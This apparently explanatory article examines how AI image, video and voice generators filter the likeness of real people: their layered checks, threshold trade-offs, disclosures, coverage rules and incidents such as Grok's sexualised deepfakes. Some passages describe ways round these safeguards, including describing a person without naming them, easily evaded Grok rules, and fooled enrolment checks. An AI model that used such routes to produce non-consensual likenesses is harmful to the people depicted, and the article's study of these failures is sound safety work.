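# How Well AI Voice and Image Generators Block the Likeness of Real People

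## What an identity filter checks and where it acts

Image, video and voice generators are AI systems that produce pictures, clips or speech from a request, usually a written sentence (the prompt), sometimes with a photo or recording attached. Developers train them on very large collections of pictures and recordings, many of them of real people, and the best systems can produce a face or voice realistic enough to fool the person's acquaintances. People can use them to commit fraud or to make sexual images of others without their consent, so many of the companies that run generators try to block the likeness of real people who haven't given permission. An identity filter is any check in a generator meant to stop it from producing a recognisable real person without permission.

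An identity filter consists of several checks at different points between the request and the published result. Each check examines different material, and one can pass what another would have blocked.

### One request, five points of control

Suppose a woman uploads a photo of her brother to a hosted generator, which runs on the company's own servers, and asks for a picture of a famous singer handing him a birthday cake. Her request includes the singer's name, but the company may have only a photo of her brother and never learn his name.

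A filter can first block a likeness at the prompt. Checking the prompt takes little compute because no picture has been generated yet, and names are easy to detect. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model in ChatGPT's image generator compares each request with the company's policies and refuses those that violate them. Google's guidelines for the Gemini image models list a "Celebrity" filter with separate codes for blocked prompts and blocked pictures. But a prompt check examines only text, so it can catch the singer's name but not the brother's face, and it has no name to match when an indirect prompt only describes the person.

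The next check comes when a user uploads an image. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a generator that could transform uploaded images with photorealistic results, so a user no longer had to name anyone to get a likeness. OpenAI now runs uploaded images through a safety model and also analyses the photo and text together, to catch malicious edits. A protected list (the set of people whose faces or voices a filter is told to block) does little to help the brother, because no company holds a reference photo of every private person. For people like him, the safeguard is mostly the user's word. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), on the company's video generator Sora, describes a rule that let users animate photos of family and friends after attesting that everyone shown had consented. Some voice services go further and ask the speaker to record a statement of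 consent.

Upload checks can also block authorised uses. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a post on Google's developer forum, Xerost described a planned service that would make short videos of an artist under a signed licence. Google's video model rejected the artist's reference photo before generation began. If the account is accurate, the filter recognised the artist correctly but blocked a licensed use, because a photograph doesn't show whether its subject has signed a contract.

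The third point is the model's own training. A developer can remove material from the training data so that the model never learns to connect a name with a face, or can train the finished model to decline or soften certain requests. OpenAI says it filters its data to reduce personal information but does not explain how far this covers the faces of well-known people. *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a rough measure of the second method for the previous version. OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce images that break any of its rules, not only those on likeness, and counted the violating images before any filter removed them. In the ordinary mode, 22.0% of the images violated a rule, compared with 6.7% in the "thinking" mode, which OpenAI had trained to turn such requests into harmless pictures.

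Training offers limited protection in the birthday picture example, because the model can copy the brother's face from the photo without having learned it beforehand. But training is the only one of the five controls that still applies when people download a model and run it at home. The company's checks on prompts, uploads and outputs run on its own servers, so a downloaded model doesn't include them.

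The fourth check is on the finished image, before the user sees it. Only this check can catch a likeness regardless of how the user worded the request. OpenAI runs the same safety model over each finished image. Customers of Google's older Imagen models could infer that outputs had been blocked by counting the images they received. Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* explains that when fewer images come back than the customer requested, the filters have removed the rest.

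A filter has more to check in video and speech. For Sora, OpenAI examined multiple frames of each clip and a transcript of the audio. A transcript helps catch threats or a fraudulent sales pitch, but it contains only the words, so it cannot show whose voice is speaking. OpenAI's public description of Sora includes no step that compares the voice with a known speaker's.

The last check is a scan of shared content. OpenAI automatically scanned everything on Sora's social feed and used human reviewers for the most serious harms. People who had registered their own likeness could see every video that used it, including other users' drafts, and could delete the video or withdraw permission. A company can do this only on platforms it runs. If the woman downloads the birthday picture and posts it on another site, the generator's operator no longer has any control over it.

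The best public figures on how much the layers add to one another come from the Images 2.0 test, again for all policies together. In the ordinary mode, graders found 685 violating images among 3,112. By OpenAI's count, the image check caught 598 of them and the prompt check caught 529. Both checks caught 469, the image check alone caught 129, the prompt check alone caught 60, and both missed 27, or 3.9% of the violating images. In the thinking mode, the combined filter missed 12.5%, probably because training had already dealt with the easier cases and left the filters with the harder ones.

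### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Discussions of deepfakes raise three questions: whom the user asked for, whom the output resembles, and whether the picture or recording is synthetic. Software that answers one of them may be useless for the others.

A prompt check examines the request and an output check looks for a resemblance in the result, so the two can disagree. The woman might name a minor local singer whom the model never learned to draw and get an invented face, in which case blocking her request would protect no one's likeness. Or she might ask for "a jazz singer" and get a face that any fan would recognise, which a filter that only checks prompts would miss.

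Whether something is synthetic is a separate question. A bank needs to know this when a caller sounds like a customer, as does a newspaper when it receives a video from an unknown sender. The operator of a generator already knows that all of its outputs are synthetic, because its own model made them. Even a perfect deepfake detector run on those outputs would flag both the singer with the cake and a watercolour of a lighthouse, so it would not help the operator decide which one to block.

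The operator can pass on what it knows about a file's origin. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of where a file came from, and adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. For Sora, OpenAI also kept internal search tools that could trace a picture or a sound back to the product. The metadata and watermark help outsiders recognise a synthetic file, but they don't record whether the person in it consented to the use of their likeness.

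Upload is the only point at which a generator has to consider whether media is synthetic, because a user may submit a cloned voice as proof of consent. Competitions in detecting spoofed speech (synthetic or converted speech in a target person's voice) mostly measure whether a recording is synthetic, so a low error rate in them is not evidence that a filter can identify whose voice a generator has just produced.

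### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Software usually measures how alike two faces or voices are by comparing their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a recognition model computes from a face or voice. Developers train the model to produce similar lists for samples of the same person and dissimilar lists for samples of different people. Embeddings typically have a few hundred numbers, but two are enough to show the idea.

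Suppose the singer's reference photo has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and a generated picture has (0.6, 0.8). For lists scaled to length 1, as these are, a common similarity score multiplies the numbers pair by pair and adds the results, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A second picture with the embedding (0, 1) scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60. Identical lists score 1. The filter treats two samples as the same person if their score is above a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, it would block the first picture and pass the second.

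Two things can go wrong. A missed likeness is an output that depicts a protected person and gets through. A false block is an output or request that the filter stops although it depicts no protected person. Take ten generated pictures that do show the singer, with invented scores of 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.80, 0.77, 0.73, 0.69, 0.64, 0.58 and 0.49. Ten more show other women, some of whom look rather like her, and score 0.71, 0.66, 0.60, 0.55, 0.51, 0.46, 0.41, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.22. The two groups overlap, so no threshold gets every picture right:

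| Threshold | Missed likenesses (of 10) | False blocks (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 5 |

Lowering the threshold catches more pictures of the singer but also blocks more pictures of women who merely resemble her. Only a better recognition model, one that separates the two groups of scores more clearly, reduces both errors. At a threshold of 0.62, each error has a rate of 20%, and this shared rate is called the equal error rate (EER). Researchers like it because it summarizes a system in one number that doesn't depend on which threshold someone chooses.

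The equal error rate (EER), the rate at the threshold where a filter's miss rate equals its false-alarm rate, is a poor guide to where a company should set its filter. Suppose one output in a thousand depicts a protected person and the filter runs at an EER of 2%. Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 depict someone protected, and the filter misses 2 of those. It also blocks 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about 95% of the outputs it blocks are harmless. An operator with paying customers will be tempted to raise the threshold and accept more missed likenesses.

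Companies openly make this trade-off for harmful content in general. Google's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*, a page for Imagen customers, describes three levels of filtering. The strictest removes the most images, and the loosest comes with a warning that objectionable content may increase. OpenAI adjusted "prompt filters, blocklists, and classifier thresholds" after outside testers attacked Sora 2, according to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025).

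Developers have not made public whether these image filters compare face embeddings. OpenAI describes its monitor as a model trained to reason about content policies. Such a model could recognise a celebrity much as a person does, without a reference photo or an explicit score. It also misses some real likenesses and blocks some acceptable images, and training it to be stricter reduces the first error but increases the second. OpenAI has been more specific about speech, where a classifier compares GPT-4o's voice output with an allowlist of approved voices.

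### What developers disclose

OpenAI and Google have retired some of the best-documented products. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives April 26, 2026 as the day the Sora app and website closed, and September 24 as the end date for the interface that let other companies build on it. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported in October on a possible return. Google set August 17, 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for all Imagen models, and its *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* directs customers to the Gemini image models. As of December 2026, the two companies' current image generators are ChatGPT Images 2.5 and the Gemini models. The Sora and Imagen documents are still useful for understanding how the layers work.

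OpenAI publishes the order of its checks and some test results. For Sora 2, it reported both how much unsafe material its filters missed and how much harmless material they wrongly blocked, which is unusual. To measure these errors, it ran thousands of hostile prompts through a version of the model that would comply with them. For sexual content that used a person's likeness, the filters missed 1.6% of the unsafe outputs and wrongly blocked 2.4% of the harmless ones. These are good results, but they only measure how well the system detects sexual content. They don't cover an exact likeness of a real person in a non-sexual scene, such as a fully clothed singer with a cake.

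The card for Images 2.5 is less informative on this point, because it gives no separate figure for likeness and none for false blocks. OpenAI puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a category called "Other", together with religious satire, attempts to defeat the safeguards and several other things. For one of the two models behind the product, 1.64% of the test prompts in this category ended with a violating image that the filters would have let through. That percentage understates how often the filters fail, because most of the prompts led to a safe image without any block. Among prompts that the system either blocked or answered with a violating image, about 6% got through.

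Google discloses categories and controls, but no error rates for the celebrity filter. The filter covers a "photorealistic representation of a celebrity", though Google can approve individual customers' projects for such content, according to its guidelines for the Veo video models. Google also tells Imagen customers that it withholds the confidence scores of some sensitive filters. There is a reasonable case for this, because an attacker could use the scores to see how close each attempt had come, but it also prevents outsiders from working out where the threshold lies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) lists dataset filtering, several kinds of training and product-level filters among its safeguards, but does not include likeness in its list of six kinds of harmful content.

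A filter can be documented but not switched on. According to Google's reference pages for developers, a setting controls images of prominent people, and the model may generate them unless the developer chooses otherwise. This is consistent with findings from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. The Gemini model known as Nano Banana Pro produced public figures in response to all nine of NewsGuard's prompts that asked for them.

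*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of fourteen such models, likewise notes that openness about safeguards varies by developer. The OpenAI and Google documents refer to "public figures", "celebrities" and "prominent people", but neither company's documents specify who is included.

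## Which people a filter protects

The terms "celebrity" and "public figure" exclude most people, and they don't specify how closely a picture must resemble someone to count as depicting them. A company that defines its terms narrowly can block likenesses of nearly everyone it means to protect and still allow recognisable likenesses of many other people.

### When an output depicts someone

A person is identifiable in an output if people who know their face or voice would take the output to depict them. The general public can recognise famous people but hardly anyone else. Acquaintances can recognise a familiar face even in a blurred or badly lit picture, but most people are bad at judging whether two photos show the same stranger. A human moderator would have the same difficulty with a picture of someone they have never met, such as a user's brother. Recognition software can match a face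 that no moderator knows, but only if it has a reference photo, and the features it measures aren't always the ones people notice.

Laws on digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a person's voice or appearance, tend to depend on whether people can recognise the person. A California law in force since 2025 covers replicas of dead people that are highly realistic and "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". The NO FAKES Act, a proposed US federal law against unauthorised replicas, used the same phrase as introduced in 2025. The phrase itself leaves open whether recognition by a few friends is enough.

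Canada's federal privacy law, PIPEDA, is broader. It has no special rule for replicas, but it covers "information about an identifiable individual". In June 2026 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada decided that this includes AI-generated pictures of real people. Its *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) explains that a deepfake appears to be about a specific person, so it is that person's information even if everything it shows is false.

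These definitions differ on hard cases, such as a caricature of a politician. The public may recognise the politician from a few exaggerated lines, while software trained on photographs may score the drawing as a poor match. California's definition excludes the caricature because it isn't highly realistic, and Google's celebrity filter covers only photorealistic pictures. The Canadian wording doesn't require realism. A company that wants to allow satire would do better to make an explicit exception for caricatures than to treat them as if they depicted no real person.

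A photorealistic picture of a 70-year-old actor at 25 is realistic enough for any of these laws, and people who saw the early films will recognise the actor. Younger viewers may not, and face recognition becomes less reliable as the age gap between two pictures grows. Because the actor is still identifiable, a protected list needs reference photos from the whole career, not only recent ones.

The person who consents to a voice clone may not be the person listeners recognise. Suppose an impersonator lets a company clone his voice, and a customer uses the clone to imitate a famous actor in an advertisement. Listeners would take the voice for the actor's, so the actor is identifiable, even though every recording came from a willing speaker. A filter that compares the advertisement only with the impersonator's consent recording would find a match and allow it.

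A composite of two faces may depict both people, one of them or neither. Suppose two singers have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their similarity is 0. If an even blend of their faces had an embedding exactly midway between theirs, it would be (0.71, 0.71) after scaling to length 1, and it would score 0.71 with each singer. A filter with a threshold of 0.75 would pass the blend, and one with a threshold of 0.62 would block it as a likeness of both. The blend would score higher if the singers looked more alike. For a starting similarity *s*, its score with each is √((1 + *s*)/2), so a similarity of 0.3 gives about 0.81. The embeddings of real blends don't fall exactly midway, and whatever the score, the picture depicts neither singer if neither singer's fans recognize them in it.

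A famous person who has died is usually easy to identify, but it is hard to decide whose permission counts. A private person known only to friends is hard to protect because the people who could recognise the likeness almost never run the filter.

### Three rules of coverage

A company that knows what counts as a likeness still needs a rule for whose likeness to block. The three main rules differ in how they treat people the company has never heard of.

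| Rule | A person unknown to the company | What the filter must know |
|---|---|---|
| Block everyone listed | Allowed | Names and reference samples for everyone on the list |
| Block unless the person opted in | Blocked | Whether the output shows a real person at all, and whether that person has agreed |
| Allow unless the person objected | Allowed | Who has objected, and how to recognise them |

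A list of famous people is the easiest kind of filter to build, but someone at the company has to decide who is famous enough to include, and the list goes out of date whenever someone suddenly becomes famous.

Opt-in coverage promises the most protection but is the hardest to enforce. If a photorealistic face matches nobody on file, a filter can't determine from the picture alone whether it belongs to a private person or to no one. Blocking every such face would make the generator useless for most scenes with people in them.

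OpenAI adopted an opt-in rule when it launched Sora 2 in September 2025. Users could not generate public figures from text, and the company said it would block all other real people unless they had enrolled through a feature called cameo, later renamed characters. OpenAI also restricted uploads of photos showing photorealistic people and did not accept video uploads. These limits were cruder than identifying each person, but they protected private people whom OpenAI could not have identified, because without a photo a model can hardly reproduce a face it never learned.

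OpenAI later gave up part of that protection with its attestation rule for photos of family and friends. The rule let someone else attest that a private person had consented, where OpenAI had previously required consent from that person directly. As of March 2026, OpenAI still took measures to block the likenesses of public figures who hadn't enrolled.

Enrolment also gives people some say over how others use their likeness. Sora's enrolled users could turn on stricter limits against embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance. The boxer and internet personality Jake Paul instead invited everyone to use his face. Scientific American's *Jake Paul’s Sora Stunt Previews Risks and Rewards of a Deepfake Marketplace* describes the resulting videos, which showed him giving makeup tutorials and shoplifting from a Taco Bell. Paul said they received more than a billion views in six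 days. The article points out that a person can agree to being copied and still suffer from a malicious or selectively edited video.

An opt-out rule requires the least work from the company and the most from everyone else, because people have to learn that a generator exists before they can object to it. If the generator takes its pictures from user accounts, people can opt out through an account setting, and the company does not need face recognition to apply it. The setting does not cover photos of them that someone else took and posted.

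### Why a list leaves out private people

A company usually has no reference photo of a private person, such as the brother in the birthday picture. Even with the photo his sister uploaded, it can't reliably learn who he is or what he wants. A list of 10,000 celebrities would be generous, but it would cover only about one in 800,000 people worldwide.

A company could extend the list by collecting faces from social media, but building that database would itself use people's faces without their consent, which the filter is meant to prevent. Voluntary enrolment avoids this, but the company still needs biometric data (measurements of the body that can identify someone) to compare with each output. It can reduce the risk from a data breach by deleting the original photos and keeping only embeddings, but a thief with the same recognition model could still use those to identify people. Scientific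 American notes that exposed biometric data "can’t simply be reset like a leaked password".

For many people, enrolling is not worth it. They would have to give their face and voice to a company whose product they may never use, and then do the same for every other generator. Outsiders have also fooled Sora's enrolment check, and a longer list of enrolled people produces more false blocks on others who look similar. The protection lasts only as long as the product. After closing the Sora app, OpenAI said it would permanently delete all data associated with people's use of Sora once any final export period had passed. Deleting stored faces is right, but anyone who wants protection from the next generator has to enrol again.

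An alternative to blocking specific people by name is to limit what users can do with any real person's picture. A rule against undressing people in uploaded photos protects private individuals as well as celebrities, because the filter doesn't have to identify them. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reached a similar position on sexualised deepfakes. It accepted that verifying the consent of everyone depicted may be impractical for a social network or a free chatbot, and concluded that companies in this position need robust safeguards against generating such images at all.

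Rules of this kind work for content that is nearly always harmful. They don't help with a picture that looks harmless to a stranger, such as one that puts a woman in a wedding photo with a man she has left. A filter could block that picture only if it could identify her and check what she had agreed to.

### The dead

Dead people cannot opt in, so a strict opt-in rule would block every historical figure, including Abraham Lincoln in a school project. OpenAI left the dead largely unprotected when it released Sora 2. According to *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article in the University of Miami Law Review, the company continued to allow videos of dead celebrities even after it tightened its rules for living ones, and users flooded the app with videos of historical figures doing things they would never have done.

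Families protested within a week of Sora 2's launch. After Bernice King objected to videos of her father, Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI paused depictions of him and issued a joint statement with his estate. Digital Watch's *MLK estate pushback prompts new Sora 2 guardrails at OpenAI* reports that authorised representatives of historical figures could from then on ask for removal or opt out. The company also acknowledged a free-speech interest in depicting such people. Only representatives could opt out on behalf of the dead, whereas the rule for living people was opt-in.

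This compromise is defensible for someone who died two centuries ago, but much less so for someone who died last year, whose relatives may be grieving and may never have heard of the app. California's law is stricter in requiring advance consent from whoever holds the dead person's rights, with exceptions for uses such as documentary and satire. But it applies only to people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died, or gained it because they died, so it doesn't help an ordinary person's widow.

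The wording of a safeguard can also implicitly exclude the dead. In March 2026, OpenAI said that Sora blocked attempts to generate music imitating "living artists or existing works". That wording did not cover a new song in the style of a dead singer.

### Declared and actual coverage

Companies rarely publish lists of the people their filters protect, so some of the best evidence on coverage comes from cases where a stated rule failed. In October 2025 the actor Bryan Cranston found that Sora 2 users were making videos with his face and voice. OpenAI's rule at the time should have blocked these videos both because he was a public figure and because he was a real person who hadn't opted in. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that this happened while Sora 2 was still invitation-only, and that Cranston took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, the American actors'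 union.

OpenAI apologised for the Sora 2 videos of Bryan Cranston, which it called "unintentional generations", and said it had strengthened its safeguards for voice and likeness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*. It also promised to deal with complaints quickly and signed a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union, two talent agencies and the agents' trade association. All the signatories back the NO FAKES Act.

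Neither account explains why the filter missed one of the best-known actors on American television. He may have been left off a list, or the software may have failed to recognise him even though he was on it. Either way, the opt-in rule could protect him only if the software recognised him. *Bryan Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and OpenAI address AI likeness issue in Sora 2* describes the policy as a right for "all artists, performers, and individuals", but an individual without a union or an agent would have found it much harder to get the same response.

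Meta let users generate images of real people by design, not through a technical failure. On July 7, 2026, the company launched Muse Image, an image generator in its Meta AI assistant, with a feature that let users put the owner of a public Instagram account into a picture by mentioning the account. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that the feature covered any adult's public account and was on by default, and that Meta didn't notify people when someone used their likeness. Anyone who knew a person's username could use the feature on them, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*.

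Meta first defended the feature by citing protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. Those protections limit what an image can show, but critics objected to the use of people's faces without permission. The talent agency CAA, which represents many film stars, wanted Meta to obtain clear, documented consent first. SAG-AFTRA advised all Instagram users to opt out.

Meta removed the feature on July 10, three days after launch. In *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), Meta replied that it had meant to give people control over whether others could reference their public content, and that the feature had "missed the mark". People could opt out, but the setting gave no control to those who had never heard of it, which after three days must have been nearly everyone with a public account.

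The withdrawal closed only one route to a private person's likeness, because a user who has someone's photo doesn't need the person's username. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey noted in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that Muse Image accepts photos as input, and in its updated announcement, Meta still invites users to work from existing pictures.

The most serious case involves Grok, the chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In July 2025 xAI gave it an image model, Grok Imagine, that was better at preserving a person's face when editing a photo. In late December the company added an edit button to images on X, including other people's. The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised deepfakes between December 29 and January 8, more than 23,000 of them showing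 children. The Canadian regulator took no position on the exact number.

In January 2026, X's safety team said in a statement quoted by DW that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis", including for paying users. On paper, this rule protects everyone without needing a list of protected people. A second measure stopped users from generating new images of real people in such clothing, but only in places where that was illegal, so whether it protected someone depended on where the user was.

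In practice, Grok's rule about "real people" apparently protected women better than men. Some weeks after the scandal broke, Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reported that the new safeguards stopped the more obvious requests but were easy to get around.

X later told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. But X didn't say what total had halved, and xAI gave no figures for Grok's separate app and website. In its findings of June 11, 2026, the office recognised that the companies had deployed layered safeguards, but concluded that the companies had not shown that the safeguards worked. It also found that neither company had any process for checking whether the people depicted had consented.

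The companies disagreed with the findings in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). They said that they were taking all reasonable steps and that non-consensual intimate images had no place on their platforms. They also argued that obtaining consent was not their job, because users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The regulator rejected this argument because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and made it available as part of their business. It recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could prove that the safeguards were sufficient. The companies considered a suspension unwarranted, but agreed to submit quarterly reports and independent audits with evidence on how well the safeguards work.

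Oregon and Virginia have since alleged that the weak coverage was deliberate, in coordinated lawsuits filed on November 23, 2026 against X, the former xAI and their parent company, SpaceX. In its complaint, quoted in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), Virginia accuses the companies of removing "industry-standard safeguards" to win users for a lagging product. If the states can prove this, the millions of images from last winter will be poor evidence of how well a filter can work, because the companies chose not to have a proper one.

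## Requests that describe a person without naming them

A name check compares the words of a request with a list of names, while a likeness check compares the finished picture with a person. A request that describes a singer without naming her can pass the first check and fail the second, because a generator learns faces from captioned pictures, and the captions on her photos may mention her hair, stage clothes and last tour as well as her name. Any of those words might later help to produce her face.

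However, a description can only produce a real person's likeness if the model has learned that person's face, and for most people it probably hasn't. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had four openly available models draw 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages, from stars to near-unknowns, four times each by name. They compared the embeddings of the drawn faces with the embedding of a real photo of the person. In every model, the faces drawn for more famous people tended to be closer to their photos (correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.53). For unfamiliar names, the models drew a plausible face based on the gender or ethnicity the name suggested.

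The same researchers found a way to tell, without a photo, whether a model has learned a person's face. If it has, the four pictures it generates for the name tend to show the same person. If it hasn't, the faces vary more, and their average looks much like the average for other unfamiliar names. On Stable Diffusion XL, the test was 90% accurate at telling the more famous half of the real names from made-up names with nearly identical spellings. For the least famous tenth, it did little better than chance, as expected if the model never learned those people's faces.

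Models also differ in whose faces they can reproduce. Stable Diffusion XL's images of the actress Casey Wilson had a similarity of more than 0.37 to her photo, while those from the Flux models stayed below 0.07. Some users suspect that Flux's developer removed personal names from the training captions, which would weaken the link between a name and a face even without a filter.

### The Sony AI benchmark

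Hoag and colleagues at Sony AI made the most direct comparison of named and described requests. They tested fourteen image generators in March 2026 and published the results in July. Eleven were commercial services from Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Runway and Stability AI. The other three were open-weight models that the researchers ran on their own machines.

The benchmark covers 201 entities in five categories: celebrities, superheroes and villains, cartoon and manga characters, video game characters, and company logos. Each entity has nine prompts, for a total of 1,809. Three are direct prompts that give the name, and two of those also describe the entity's appearance. The other six are indirect: two short descriptions, two longer ones and two lists of keywords. A small language model wrote the descriptions, and software rejected any that contained the name or a known alias. The celebrity category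 has 46 people and 414 prompts, of which 138 are direct and 276 indirect.

A prompt can end in a refusal, a picture with nothing recognisable in it, or a picture with recognisable content. The refusal rate is the share of all prompts that the service refused. The occurrence rate is the share of all prompts, including refused ones, that led to recognisable content, which makes it easy to misread. If a generator refuses 80 of 100 prompts and all 20 remaining pictures are recognisable, its occurrence rate is only 20%, although a perfect filter would have blocked every picture it delivered.

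The three strictest services came close to this example. Amazon's Titan Image G2, Amazon's Nova Canvas and Runway's Gen-4 Image each refused about 80% of the direct prompts, and about 15 to 20% of those prompts still led to recognisable content, mostly logos. These services refused nearly 100% of the direct prompts in the other four categories, including celebrities. At the other extreme, Stability AI's services refused about 1% of all prompts.

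The models refused prompts much less often when the name was left out. The refusal rate for indirect prompts averaged 7 to 8% across all fourteen models, and would be roughly 9 or 10% for the eleven commercial services alone, since the open-weight models refused nothing. But leaving out the name also made it harder to get the intended picture. About 50% of direct prompts led to recognisable content, compared with 27 to 28% of indirect ones.

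The services refused prompts about better-known entities only 1.2 times as often as prompts about lesser-known ones, although the better-known ones were recognisable in the output 1.7 times as often. The lesser-known entities were not very obscure, though, because a language model had supplied the names and could only suggest entities it had learned about in training.

### Celebrities were the hardest to evoke

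All of these averages pool people with cartoon characters and logos, so they say little about how often a description produces a real person's face. The results by category are very different. These are the averages over the fourteen models for the longer descriptions:

| Category | Refused | Recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| Superheroes and villains | 15% | 48% |
| Company logos | 2% | 31% |
| Video game characters | 8% | 28% |
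| Cartoon and manga characters | 9% | 27% |
| Celebrities | 6% | 8% |

Short descriptions and keyword lists gave similar results for celebrities, with average refusal rates of 6% and 4% and occurrence rates of 8% and 7%. When Hoag and colleagues combined direct and indirect prompts, celebrities had by far the lowest occurrence rate, despite having the second-lowest refusal rate. So filters that visibly block requests can't be the main reason so few recognisable celebrities appeared.

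Two services account for most of the average refusal rate, which would be about 2% without them. Titan Image G2 refused between 18% and 39% of the prompts that described a celebrity, depending on the type of description. Google's Nano Banana refused 39% of the short descriptions and 34% of the long ones, but only 4% of the keyword lists.

Runway's Gen-4 Image shows the gap between names and descriptions most clearly. It refused nearly every prompt that named a celebrity but at most 2% of those that described one. A list of blocked names would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't rule out a likeness check. Only 2 to 4% of the described celebrities came out recognisable, so such a check would have had very few images to block.

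Hoag and colleagues suggest two explanations for the low celebrity rate. The descriptions were rather generic, and developers may have taken celebrities out of the training data, made the model unlearn their faces, or altered the faces in finished pictures.

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) provides good independent evidence for the first explanation. It used 50 celebrities whom the open model Stable Diffusion 1.4 could draw reliably. When prompted with a name, the unmodified model produced the right person in about 90% of images, compared with 4% for a short description and 7.5% for a long one. Although the model could draw all 50 people and had no filter to block them, its results for descriptions were close to the Sony AI averages. By contrast, descriptions of everyday objects produced the right object in more than 70% of images.

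Faces are hard to put into words, because thousands of men have blue eyes and a strong jaw, whereas a superhero has a costume that nobody else wears. Models may still produce recognisable likenesses from descriptions more often as they get better at following detailed requests. Google's Imagen 4 produced a recognisable likeness for 20% of both the short and the long celebrity descriptions, compared with 12% and 7% for the older Imagen 3.

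Hoag and colleagues also published a gallery of results for the actor Daniel Craig, with one attempt for each combination of fourteen models and four kinds of prompt. The services refused 7 of these 56 attempts, and 19 produced a recognisable likeness. The judge recognised nobody in the other 30 pictures. Half of the prompts named Craig, so 19 in 56 is not a success rate for descriptions. The descriptions were also poor, giving Craig dark hair although he is blond. In the matching galleries, Wonder Woman was recognisable in 40 of 56 attempts and the Apple logo in 34. One description of Wonder Woman also got her hair colour wrong, but it mentioned her tiara and lasso.

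### How far to trust the figures

The weakest part of the benchmark is its judge, Qwen3-VL, which classified each image by whether it contained recognisable content. Qwen3-VL is a vision-language model, meaning it can answer questions about pictures. Hoag and colleagues chose it from fourteen candidates after it achieved the best F1 score, 0.71, in a test on 14,809 labelled images. An F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged images that contained recognisable content) with recall (the share of images with recognisable content that the judge flagged), and a perfect judge scores 1. The judge was right on 68% of the images. Together, the two figures imply that it flagged about 86% of the images with recognisable content and nearly half of those without it.

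The judge's error rate can't apply directly to the images behind the 8% occurrence rate, because a judge that wrongly flagged half of all harmless pictures would have reported far more than 8%. Some of the flags counted as mistakes may also have been correct, because the human labels recorded whether an image contained the intended entity, while the judge looked for any famous person, character or logo.

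The same mismatch affects the main results. Nobody told the judge whom each prompt described, so it could count a picture of a different actor, or of a stranger in a shirt with a famous logo, as recognisable. For celebrities, this would make the reported rate too high. But the judge could also miss a good likeness of someone unfamiliar. The celebrity rate is best read as low, probably under 10%, and small differences between models mean little.

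The refusals are also hard to interpret. Services usually returned only a code for filtered content, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a name list, a prompt classifier or a check on the finished picture had caused a refusal. Nano Banana had no such code, so the researchers counted its "unknown" errors as refusals after they found by hand that it returned them for prompts that other services had filtered. Its high refusal rates for described celebrities therefore call for some caution. The prompts also often included context such as a person's occupation, which may have made refusals more likely than they would be for an ordinary user's prompts.

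The tests covered services as they were in March 2026. OpenAI and Google have since moved to newer generators, and nobody has published an equally broad test of those. The finding most likely to last is that a filter which relies on names will do little to block descriptions. How much that matters for real people depends on how well the next models can generate a particular person's face from a description.

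### Removing the person from the model

A filter tries to block images of a person but leaves the model able to draw that person. The alternative is concept erasure, which changes a trained model so that it can no longer draw a particular thing or person. If a user requests a singer who has been erased, the model should draw a different woman. A benchmark like Sony AI's would count that image as neither a refusal nor a likeness, so an outsider could not tell whether the singer had been erased or the model had never learned her face.

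Most of this research uses diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each step, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. Many erasure methods change the model so that a person's name leads to another face. This works well against the name itself. Three of the five methods that Wei and colleagues tested kept the named celebrity out of about 97% of images or more. But the model may still be able to generate the original face in response to something other than the name.

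In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove an image model's ability to generate a real person's likeness. They collected 50 pictures of Taylor Swift and made a copy of each, replacing only her face with an invented woman's. They then added noise to the original pictures and trained the model to produce the copies when it removed the noise.

The mathematics is short. A noisy training picture is *α* × original + *σ* × noise, where *α* and *σ* set the mixture. In ordinary training, the model learns to predict the noise. In VisualErase it learns to predict

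noise + (*α*/*σ*) × (original − copy).

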